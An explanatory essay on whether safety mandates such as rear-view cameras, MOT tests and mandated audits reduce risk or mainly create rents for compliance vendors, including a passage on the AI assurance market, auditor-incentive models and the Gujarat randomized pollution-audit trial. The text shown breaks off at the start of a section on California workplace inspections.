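# When safety mandates create markets for compliance vendors instead of reducing risk

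## Safety mandates and the businesses that supply them

A safety mandate is a legal requirement to buy, install or undergo something in order to reduce a risk. Examples include smoke alarms in rented flats, seat belts in new cars and periodic elevator inspections. Governments can also make people safer by requiring firms to compensate the injured, taxing the harm, or setting a target and leaving the method open. A mandate, however, specifies a purchase, so somebody has to supply what it requires. A business that does so, whether it sells a device, an inspection, a certificate or software, is a compliance vendor. Unlike most buyers, its customers are legally required to buy.

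Whether a mandated purchase makes anyone safer is a separate question from whether it makes the vendor richer.

### Devices and inspections

An equipment mandate requires a device, as the US rule on rear-view cameras does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required that, from May 2018, all new vehicles under 10,000 pounds have technology that lets the driver see a 10-by-20-foot zone directly behind the vehicle. When it announced the rule, NHTSA (2014) counted an average of 210 deaths and 15,000 injuries a year from "backover" crashes, in which a vehicle reverses into someone. It expected the rule to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had the technology.

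In 2000 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a rule requiring ships to carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a vessel's identity, position, course and speed to other ships and to stations ashore. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the rule covers all passenger ships, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and up that stay in home waters, and any ship of 300 gross tonnage and up on international voyages. All of them had to comply by the end of 2004. The rule also led to an unplanned trade, as websites began to publish the broadcasts. In December 2004 an IMO committee condemned people who did so irresponsibly, particularly if they offered services to the shipping and port industries.

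An audit mandate requires an inspection, audit, test or certificate. One example is Britain's MOT test. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency says the test checks, at least once a year, that vehicles over a set age meet roadworthiness and environmental standards. According to the motoring guide Honest John's *MoT test changes 2026*, a car must have its first test three years after registration and another every twelve months, and the law caps the fee at £54.85.

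The European Union's rules on medical devices also require audits. They sort devices into four classes by risk, and the maker of a riskier device must bring in a notified body before it can put the CE mark on the device and sell it. A notified body is a private or public organization that an EU country designates to certify products under EU law. According to the European Commission, national authorities and experts from other European countries check a candidate's organization, quality management, resources and processes before it is designated.

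Devices and inspections fail in different ways. A device acts on the hazard itself. A working camera, for example, can save a child behind the car if the driver looks at the screen. An inspection produces information, which protects people only if the inspector looks properly and reports truthfully, and the owner then fixes the fault or a regulator makes them fix it. Buyers can also judge a device more easily, because a blank camera screen is an obvious fault, whereas careful and careless inspections end in the same certificate. The vendor's income differs too, since a carmaker buys one camera per car, while the owner pays for an MOT every year until the car is scrapped.

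### Why governments require safety purchases

Economists give two main reasons for governments to regulate, and the Brookings explainer *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* illustrates both with standard examples. One is harm to people outside the sale, called an externality. For example, a factory dumps chemical waste in a river and a fishery downstream loses fish. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the fish, so the factory pollutes more than it would if they did. In principle the fishery and the factory could strike a bargain, but only if property rights are clear and negotiation is easy, and bargaining breaks down when the harm spreads over many people.

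Backover crashes fit this pattern closely because the car's buyer is inside it and the victim is behind it. In NHTSA's figures, children under five accounted for 31 percent of backover deaths and people 70 or older for another 26 percent. Ship transponders are somewhat similar, since much of their benefit goes to the crews of other vessels, who can see the ship coming.

The other reason is that buyers often cannot judge safety themselves. In an example from Brookings, a drug company with teams of scientists could profit by hiding a side effect from patients, who have only a leaflet. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials on patients' behalf. A firm's concern for its reputation gives buyers some protection, but less when the harm appears late or nobody can trace it to the product. The EU's notified bodies exist for much the same reason, since hardly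 any patients can assess a hip implant.

Neither reason requires a compulsory purchase in particular. The sociologist Kenworthy (2025), in *Regulatory policy*, favors penalties for injuries and deaths in much of workplace safety, because a firm that pays for each injury can choose the most effective way to prevent it and has a reason to go beyond the legal minimum. He makes an exception for hazards such as asbestos, where disease appears long after exposure and its cause is hard to establish. Penalties come too late in such cases, so the government has to prescribe the precaution.

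A safety mandate reduces risk only if it adds to what people would have bought anyway. By 2014 many carmakers were already fitting rear-view technology because customers wanted it, and NHTSA's forecast of 58 to 69 lives saved a year included the vehicles that already had it. The rule requiring cameras therefore saves fewer lives than the cameras do.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

An agency that orders inspections can send its own staff, but it often relies on a third-party audit, a check by an organization that is neither the regulated firm nor the regulator. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reviewed the practice in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). By then, American agencies were using private organizations to check imported food, children's products, medical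 devices, telephones and electrical equipment in workplaces. They did so because they had more firms and products to police without matching growth in their budgets, and because private inspectors could visit more often, bring expertise and work in the countries where the goods came from.

Under these programs the regulated firm generally chooses and pays its own inspector, which is called a client-pays arrangement. A driver choosing a garage for the MOT is a small example. In *Harnessing Private Regulation*, McAllister (2014) studied eight American programs and found that in all but two, a firm that wanted to show compliance had "no choice but to contract with a third party". Half of the eight concerned voluntary labels, such as the one for organic food, so only the programs on compulsory standards can count as audit mandates.

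This arrangement appeals to governments because the regulated firm, not the taxpayer, pays the inspector. But an inspector who fails too many customers may lose them. ACUS suggested safeguards, including requiring firms to change inspectors after a certain number of assessments and having the agency audit a sample of the inspectors' work each year.

The newest trade of this sort is AI assurance, the business of evaluating, auditing or certifying AI systems for others to rely on. One of its methods is the AI evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a fixed set of questions put to one model after another. Another is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, counts a red team's ability to adapt its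 attack to the system as a key advantage over fixed benchmarks. The review also warns that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources. Unlike a garage that tests brakes against a known standard, a red team that finds nothing cannot be sure it tried the right attack.

Some governments have begun to compel purchases from this trade, as in Illinois's AI audit law, while others so far mostly encourage it. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in September 2025, aims to improve the market's quality and increase its growth. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the roadmap's description of assurance as providing ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness" of AI systems. The roadmap's measures, listed in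 techUK's *One year on*, include a consortium to professionalize the market, a skills framework and an innovation fund. Ministers told Parliament, in DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, that the market could be worth as much as £18.8 billion in gross value added by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to adopting AI. The plan is not a mandate, since nobody has to buy anything under it, but the industry could reach that size without preventing any accidents.

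### Rent, with an invented example

Economists use the word "rent" for income above what a supplier needs to stay in business. Suppliers of compulsory products or services do not always earn rent. When they do, it is because the law guarantees their customers or keeps out their competitors.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a law requires each of 10,000 ships to carry a safety device. In a competitive market the device would sell for $30,000, which covers parts, labor and enough profit to keep the makers in business. But only two firms have approval to sell it, and they charge $50,000.

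Rent = 10,000 × ($50,000 − $30,000) = $200 million

Shipowners spend $500 million, of which $300 million is the real cost of supplying the devices. The suppliers collect the other $200 million as rent, whether or not the devices prevent any accidents. If the devices prevent 100 deaths, the owners have paid $5 million for each life saved, including $2 million in rent.

Guaranteed demand alone does not explain the extra $20,000 a ship. With a dozen approved makers, each would undercut the others until the price fell to somewhere near $30,000, even though every shipowner still had to buy. The MOT is a real example. Owners of cars over three years old must have the test, yet garages often advertise it at around £35 to £45, well under the legal maximum, to attract and retain business, according to Which?'s *How to pass an MOT check*. Some may make the money back on repairs, so the low prices don't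 prove that garages earn no rent, but they do show that garages compete on price even when the purchase is compulsory.

Vendors can earn lasting rents only if something keeps other sellers out, such as a patent, a shortage of official approvals, or a specification that only one firm's product meets. Kenworthy notes that existing firms that see a rule coming may stop fighting it and instead press for standards or licenses that keep newcomers out, a possibility that economic theories of regulation develop at length. Slow administration can also create a barrier. Very few notified bodies had been designated when the EU's current medical device regulations took effect, and the European Commission has acknowledged that the shortage created bottlenecks in getting products to market. Such a shortage could produce rents, but it does not by itself show that anyone raised fees.

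### Four possible results

The questions about risk and rent together give four possible results. The invented ship device can illustrate them all.

| | Suppliers earn rent | Suppliers earn no rent |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk falls** | The device prevents deaths, and owners pay $500 million for $300 million worth of equipment | The device prevents deaths, and owners pay $300 million, about what it costs to supply |
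| **Risk does not fall** | Owners pay $500 million for no added safety, and $200 million of it is rent | Owners pay $300 million for no added safety, and the makers earn an ordinary living |

Vendor profits do not show whether a safety rule is justified. Spending $300 million on a useless device is a waste even at a fair price. If the device saves lives but two firms overcharge for it, the sensible response may be to keep the requirement and approve more sellers. A mandate for ships, cars or AI therefore has four possible results, depending on whether it reduces risk and whether vendors overcharge, and the evidence often addresses only one of those two questions.

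### What would count as evidence

Finding out whether risk fell requires an outcome measure, which counts the harm itself, such as deaths or injuries, rather than certificates or completed checks. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) told agencies comparing the cost-effectiveness of rules to prefer final outcomes, such as injuries reduced or lives saved, to intermediate ones, such as crashes avoided. The White House (2025) later ordered the office to revoke that version and reinstate the one from 2003, but the distinction still holds.

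The British government planned to move a car's first MOT test from three years to four, but dropped the plan after protests from safety groups and from the motoring industry, whose garages sell the tests. The objections rested on a figure, cited by Honest John, that one car in ten fails its first test because of dangerous tires or brakes. That figure measures defects, and only crash data can show how many crashes those defects would have caused in the extra year.

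Researchers have several ways to study how a safety mandate affects risk and how much excess profit vendors earn from it. Economic theory can identify who stands to gain from a rule and why an auditor might go easy on a paying client, but not how large either effect is in a real industry. A randomized experiment, which assigns a stricter or different regime by lottery, isolates the effect of the change, but only for the firms and the place in the trial. Comparing inspectors who are paid by firms with those who are not can reveal a gap in results, but the two groups may be inspecting different kinds of customers.

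Before-and-after comparisons can cover a whole country, but other things change over the same years. Kenworthy gives the example of American railroads. In the 1890s trainmen died at a rate of 852 per 100,000 a year, and an 1893 law required air brakes and automatic couplers on all freight trains. Deaths fell, but over the following decades employers also became liable for compensating injured workers at a fixed rate, and companies hired safety engineers and set up safety committees. Deaths across all American workplaces fell from 62 per 100,000 workers a year in the early 1900s to 4 in the 2010s, but that decline doesn't show how much the brakes and couplers contributed.

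Accident records can show in detail how particular people died, including people killed by the safety equipment itself, as has happened with lifeboats. But they omit the accidents that a device prevented. Court filings, company accounts and lobbying disclosures are the best evidence of who earned what and who asked for the rule. They are a poor guide to whether the product works, since a manufacturer can lobby hard for a device that saves lives.

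## Economic theory: who gains from a mandate, and why auditors go easy

### How a small industry gets the rule it wants

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for that industry's benefit. He thought an industry could obtain regulation from politicians in return for political support, whereas most economists at the time saw regulation as a remedy for problems such as pollution and hidden defects.

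Stigler's argument begins with the government's power to compel, which companies lack. An industry may want the government to use that power to give it cash, keep out new rivals, hold back competing products, promote products that go with its own, or fix prices. A cash subsidy is less attractive than it seems, because it draws in new firms, which then share it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckoned that refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to split it with every newcomer to refining. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

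Voters put up with this because each loses so little. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the price of each of 15 million cars, and three suppliers split the $150 million equally. A driver has little reason to fight over $10, but each supplier gains $50 million and can afford lobbyists. Small groups also organize more easily than large ones, an idea that ProMarket (2021), the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces to the economist Mancur Olson. In a large group, people share the benefit of lobbying whether or not they paid for it, so most leave the work to others.

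Politicians respond to the same imbalance. A legislator who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten enemies, each ready to fund an opponent, while the voters whose money the legislator saved barely notice.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s states set looser weight limits on trucks where more farmers owned them, where the roads were better, and where railroads hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, trucks could carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if they served two or more. In his second test, on occupational licensing, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he claimed only a "modicum" of support from comparing occupations.

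Stigler wrote mostly about regulated industries rather than the compliance vendors that sell to them. His reasoning still applies to vendors, but it also predicts resistance to the mandates they seek. He argued that an occupation that works for a single industry with few employers will struggle to get a licensing law, because the employers can organize against it. By the same logic, vendors should find it easier to win a mandate that scattered households pay for than one that falls on a few large companies.

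### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account leaves out the people who campaign for safety rules because they want fewer deaths. The economist Bruce Yandle included them in his. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

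In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used Sunday closing laws to explain how regulation wins political support. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because the closures remove their competition. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers supply money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that neither group is enough alone and that they care about different parts of the law. Bootleggers want to stop legal sales on Sunday, but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking.

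Yandle's most relevant example is an equipment mandate. The 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule, as did interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States. Western producers of cleaner coal lost much of their selling point. Yandle regarded rules that name a technology, instead of setting a limit and letting firms choose how to meet it, as a sign of such an alliance, especially when a firm holds a patent on the technology.

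Nearly every safety mandate has sincere supporters and someone who sells what it requires, so finding both reveals little about whether the rule works. The theory is more useful as a guide to a mandate's details. If campaigners want fewer deaths and a vendor wants its own product written into the law, their interests diverge over the wording of the specification.

### Drivers who take back the safety

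A mandate can also fall short without any lobbying. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns among the devices the federal government required in American cars in the 1960s. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to them by taking more risks.

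Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive sooner. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, which lowers the price of speed, so some drivers will go faster. With invented numbers:

Deaths = crashes × chance of death in each crash

Without seat belts, 1,000 crashes with a 10 percent chance of death would kill 100 people. If belts cut that chance to 6 percent and people drove as before, 60 would die. If drivers sped up and crashes rose by a quarter, 75 would die. Crashes would have to rise by two thirds, to about 1,667, to cancel the whole benefit. Some of the additional victims would be pedestrians, whom the driver's belt doesn't protect.

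Peltzman's statistics pointed to that extreme case, with more but milder crashes and no fall in total deaths. He has since disowned the method but kept the idea. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also rejected the common belief that he opposes seat belts.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the devices' engineering benefits seemed to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Formula One drivers between 1963 and 1973 do seem to have completely offset the benefits of safer cars, on average, according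 to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*. But racing drivers are paid to turn extra safety into speed, so they are a poor guide to how commuters behave.

The strongest modern support for Peltzman comes from Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including about 270 who switched to a car with an airbag and a similar number who switched to antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they had no data on speed, and only 16 of the 646 accidents caused an evident injury or worse, which is so few that the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

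*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduces deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) linked stricter laws, which let police stop a driver for a seat belt violation alone, to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

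Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, compare such results with crash tests and studies of police reports, which imply that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent. They blame the gap on methods that look only at crashes and so cannot count the crashes that careful drivers avoided or the extra crashes that bolder drivers caused.

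Arithmetic may explain part of the gap, however. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, and a law leads another 20 people in every hundred to buckle up, deaths fall by roughly 10 percent even if nobody drives differently. Careful people also tend to buckle up first, so belts on the remaining drivers may do less than the average suggests. The evidence supports some offsetting in some settings, but not Peltzman's original finding that drivers fully offset the benefit.

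### An auditor's arithmetic

Audit mandates have a different weakness, which comes from the client-pays arrangement. A small model shows how it works. An inspector finds a serious fault and can either fail the client or pass it falsely. Four quantities matter:

- *V* is the profit the inspector expects from this client's future business.
- *q* is the chance that the client leaves because the inspector failed it.
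- *p* is the chance that somebody exposes a false pass.
- *L* is what exposure would cost the inspector.

Failing the client costs the inspector *q × V* on average, and passing it falsely costs *p × L*. An inspector who cares only about money passes the client falsely whenever

*q × V > p × L*

Suppose the client brings the inspector $2,000 of profit a year and would stay for ten years, so that *V* is $20,000 (ignoring interest). The client has a 50 percent chance of leaving if it fails the inspection. A false pass has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, which would cost the inspector $300,000. On average, honesty then costs the inspector $10,000 and leniency costs $6,000, so the inspector earns more by being lenient.

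| Situation | Cost of failing the client | Cost of a false pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10,000 | $6,000 | False pass |
| Only inspector in the area, so *q* is 10 percent | $2,000 | $6,000 | Honest fail |
| Many rival inspectors, so *q* is 90 percent | $18,000 | $6,000 | False pass |
| Many rivals, but back-checks raise *p* to 10 percent | $18,000 | $30,000 | Honest fail |
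| Many rivals, but exposure also brings $1 million in damages | $18,000 | $26,000 | Honest fail |

Competition among inspectors helps the customer, as it does in most trades, but here the customer wants a pass. A client that fails can try another inspector if the area has more than one. Researchers have examined this possibility among competing emissions-test stations.

Reputation ought to restrain the inspector, and the model shows when it can. Suppose the $300,000 consists entirely of lost business, because all 15 of the inspector's clients, each worth $20,000, would leave after a scandal. If *n* is the number of clients, *L* equals *n × V*, the value of a client cancels out, and the inspector passes the faulty client whenever

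*q > p × n*

With 15 clients, *p × n* is 0.3, and a 50 percent chance of losing one client outweighs it. With 60 clients it is 1.2, which is higher than any possible probability of losing one client, so the inspector always does better by being honest. A large inspector has more to lose from one scandal. Competition therefore encourages leniency both by making it easier for clients to leave and by dividing them among more inspectors.

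All this assumes that clients leave an inspector they know is lenient. They will if they need the certificate to persuade somebody else, such as an insurer or a cautious buyer. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors private governance of AI over new regulation, makes this assumption when it argues that a for-profit provider of AI oversight would lose credibility and money if its assurances proved unreliable. But if the law requires a certificate and nobody checks who signed it, a reputation for leniency may bring in customers. Reputation is therefore better at keeping inspectors strict when buyers demand audits voluntarily than under a mandate that guarantees inspectors a market.

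Liability doesn't depend on customers' tastes, so it can work where reputation fails. But an inspector with $200,000 in assets cannot pay $1 million in damages, and a victim has to show that the accident came from a fault the inspector should have reported.

Governments can also reduce *V* or *q*. If firms change inspectors after a certain number of assessments, as ACUS suggests, *V* falls because the inspector will soon lose the client anyway. Assigning inspectors at random and paying them from a common fund brings *q* close to zero. Economists tested this approach with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

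The model leaves out the inspector's effort. An inspector who competes on price may spend less time looking and miss the fault. The model also leaves out income from other services. A garage that sells repairs can profit from failing a car, so a motorist may worry more about a garage that is too strict.

### Checking as ritual

An inspector can be honest and well paid by the government and still check the wrong thing. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made this case in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), his book about the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s.

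Power argues that auditors cannot watch every operation in a hospital or every lesson in a school, so they examine the organization's own system for controlling quality, largely through its records. An audit of a factory might show that every worker has signed a training form without showing that anyone can shut down the machines.

According to Power, organizations adapt to this in two ways. Some set up a department to produce the records while the real work carries on as before, which he called decoupling. Others reorganize the work itself around whatever auditors can check. He called this colonization, and it may make the work worse. When an audited organization fails spectacularly, people usually demand better audits and seldom ask whether auditing was the right response, partly because nobody has agreed on what a successful audit would achieve.

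This problem is harder to fix than a lenient inspector, because neither back-checks nor random assignment would solve it. A back-check compares one inspection with another, and both inspectors may accurately fill in the same irrelevant form. Power's account is interpretive, however, and does not measure how often auditing becomes ritual. Records can also track real hazards, and a log showing that nobody has serviced a lift for two years is a good reason to close the lift. Whether a particular audit is a ritual depends on whether its results predict accidents, and finding out requires accident data.

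### How often does industry really capture regulation?

Political scientists call it capture when an industry bends regulation to its own ends. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that critics of regulation allege it far too readily. For decades, scholars have quoted as proof of capture an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter is evidence only that one well-connected lawyer expected capture.

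Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test for capture. Anyone who alleges it should define the public interest in terms that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to cause a good part of the shift. Showing that the industry profited and had a motive is not enough. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not let in one new major airline since 1938, does not clearly meet the test, because they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They concede that the test may miss real cases. It could easily miss a vendor that shapes a technical standard in a committee and leaves no record of its motives.

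They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely. They think the weak form is probably common, in which case repeal is usually the wrong remedy. Contributors to their book examine consumer advocates, courts and White House review as possible safeguards, though the editors present the idea that capture is preventable as a hypothesis.

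Capture can also weaken a rule, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Companies subject to an audit mandate may lobby to choose their own auditors in order to escape scrutiny. If they succeed, audits are still required and auditors still collect their fees, but the audits provide little scrutiny.

Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, drew on that experience in ProMarket to call Stigler's general claim false, "even a kind of fairy tale". One of his examples is the rear-view camera rule, which car companies strenuously opposed and which the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. He argued that officials adopted such rules because they believed the benefits exceeded the costs. He accepted that industries sometimes obtain rules that protect them, as taxi companies may when a city bans Uber. He also thought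 industry could influence officials by shaping what they believe, without any threat or promise.

Sunstein's examples are strong evidence against the words "as a rule", but he picked them himself from rules he had worked on. They also leave out compliance vendors. Carmakers opposed the camera rule, but Sunstein doesn't discuss the makers of cameras and screens, who stood to gain most directly. Susan Dudley, who ran the same White House office from 2007 to 2009, looked back on her time in government in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) and found Yandle's pattern "universal". Both accounts can be true, since officials may sincerely believe in a rule that also enriches particular companies.

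### What a supplier's gain leaves open

Stigler thought researchers could infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some, whether or not the rule works.

Peltzman, who did much to extend Stigler's theory, later accepted a milder version of it. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he pointed out that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still restrict competition. For instance, requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective imposes costs that large companies bear more easily than small innovators. This is a reason to look for a cheaper way to test drugs, but it does not show that the testing fails to protect patients.

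The scrubber rule likewise helped eastern coal interests and probably cost the country more than necessary, but only measurements of sulfur in the air can show how much pollution it prevented.

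## Randomised experiments on inspections and audits

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The state's High Court set up the system because government inspections seemed to be failing. A team of auditors visits the plant in each of three seasons, samples its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Teams must renew their certificates every two years and may audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm may audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing false reports.

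In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that auditors, factory owners and officials all told them the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and testing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking the samples at all. Factory owners went to court to end the audits, which they argued the Board ignored, but they lost.

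The law guaranteed these auditors customers, but competition had pushed the price below the cost of doing the job properly. That doesn't look like a market with large rents, although auditors who invented readings had few costs and may have made some profit even at a low price.

The researchers and the Board randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a new system for 2009 and 2010. Most of the 473 plants were textile factories. The new system made four changes.

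The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. Auditors could therefore no longer win business from these plants by being known as lenient.

The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling with a small margin, and it did not depend on what the auditor reported.

Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, for the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges did not audit plants of this kind, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

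In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, ranking them by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What the auditors reported, and what the plants emitted

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The clearest comparison is for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors put 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks put 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it:

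| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

A reading just below the limit shows the client complying without raising suspicion. Under the old system, 29 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent.

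In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations when they were assigned at random and paid from the central pool, which is evidence that the new system did not just attract more honest auditors.

Technicians measured emissions at 408 of the plants about six months after the last audit visit. Excluding plants that were also in a separate trial of extra inspections, Duflo and colleagues found that pollution under the new system averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and in Gujarat they vary enormously. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per liter. The average reading at plants that discharged without further treatment was 191 milligrams per liter, against a limit of 30.

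Most of the gain came from water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The anti-poverty research network J-PAL, in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, reports a 28 percent reduction for air and water pollutants together, which could leave the impression that both improved. Nearly all the reduction also came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed.

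The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut in more than 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where readings were below one and a half times the limit. An honest report therefore carried a high risk of these penalties only for the worst polluters, and those plants reduced their pollution.

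A few extreme readings at plants under the old system also inflate the average. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to believe these readings were real, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Plants emitted less under the reform, but their auditors reported more pollution than auditors under the old system, and the share of readings within the limits was 15 percentage points lower. The audit reports alone would therefore have made the reform look like a failure.

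### Which change mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot separate their effects. There are some clues about the effect of pay for accuracy, because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling gradually, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The researchers did not randomize the timing, however, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors who had recently faced a back-check at an old-system plant became more accurate at such plants.

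Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, back-checks and higher fees depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. Back-checks are less effective when plants choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still get work. A higher fee without checks gives auditors no added reason to report accurately.

They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Auditors seem to have kept little of the extra money as profit. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average price, but doing the work properly cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more than making up the results. The terms must still have appealed to some auditors, since more volunteered than the trial could use.

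Every plant in the trial had to have an audit, though about three in ten filed no report in a given year. The results therefore show how to improve an audit mandate, but not whether having one is better than having none. The regulator was also willing to act, and about a tenth of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once in the year before the trial. Truthful reports would probably change much less if the regulator never punished anyone. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

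The researchers suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who may take a long time to learn a client's books. Back-checks require a second team to repeat the measurement, which is easier with wastewater than with a company's safety procedures or an AI model's behavior.

### What India did next

Gujarat kept part of the reform. According to J-PAL, in March 2015 the Board introduced statewide software that assigns auditors to plants at random, without input from auditors or officials, and plants pay a fixed price. In *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 3ie, which helped fund the trial, also credits the Board with adopting random allocation and a predetermined fee. J-PAL does not mention back-checks or bonuses for accuracy in the statewide scheme. If the parts of the reform depend on one another, the statewide version may achieve less than the trial did. J-PAL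 gives no pollution measurements for the statewide version.

India has since written random assignment into national law. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require a random method for matching auditors to projects and bar auditors with a financial interest in the company they check. The rules leave the size of the fee and how auditors receive it to later guidelines. They also list audits that an auditor undertakes "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project). Companies may therefore still choose their own auditors in some cases, depending on how officials read that clause.

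The next randomized trial in Gujarat relied on monitoring devices instead of visiting auditors. The devices, installed at 344 factories in Surat, sent live readings of particulate emissions to the regulator. Researchers randomly assigned half of the factories to a market in which plants trade permits to pollute. These plants emitted 20 to 30 percent less than those that stayed under ordinary limits. Both groups had the monitors, so the reduction came from pricing pollution rather than from the devices. This supports charging firms for harm where the government can measure it, although the market could not have worked without reliable readings.

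### Workplace inspections in California

The Gujarat trial had no group of plants exempt from the audit requirement, so evidence on whether inspections do any good has to come from elsewhere. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The inspectors worked for the state and did not depend on the employers they inspected for their next job.

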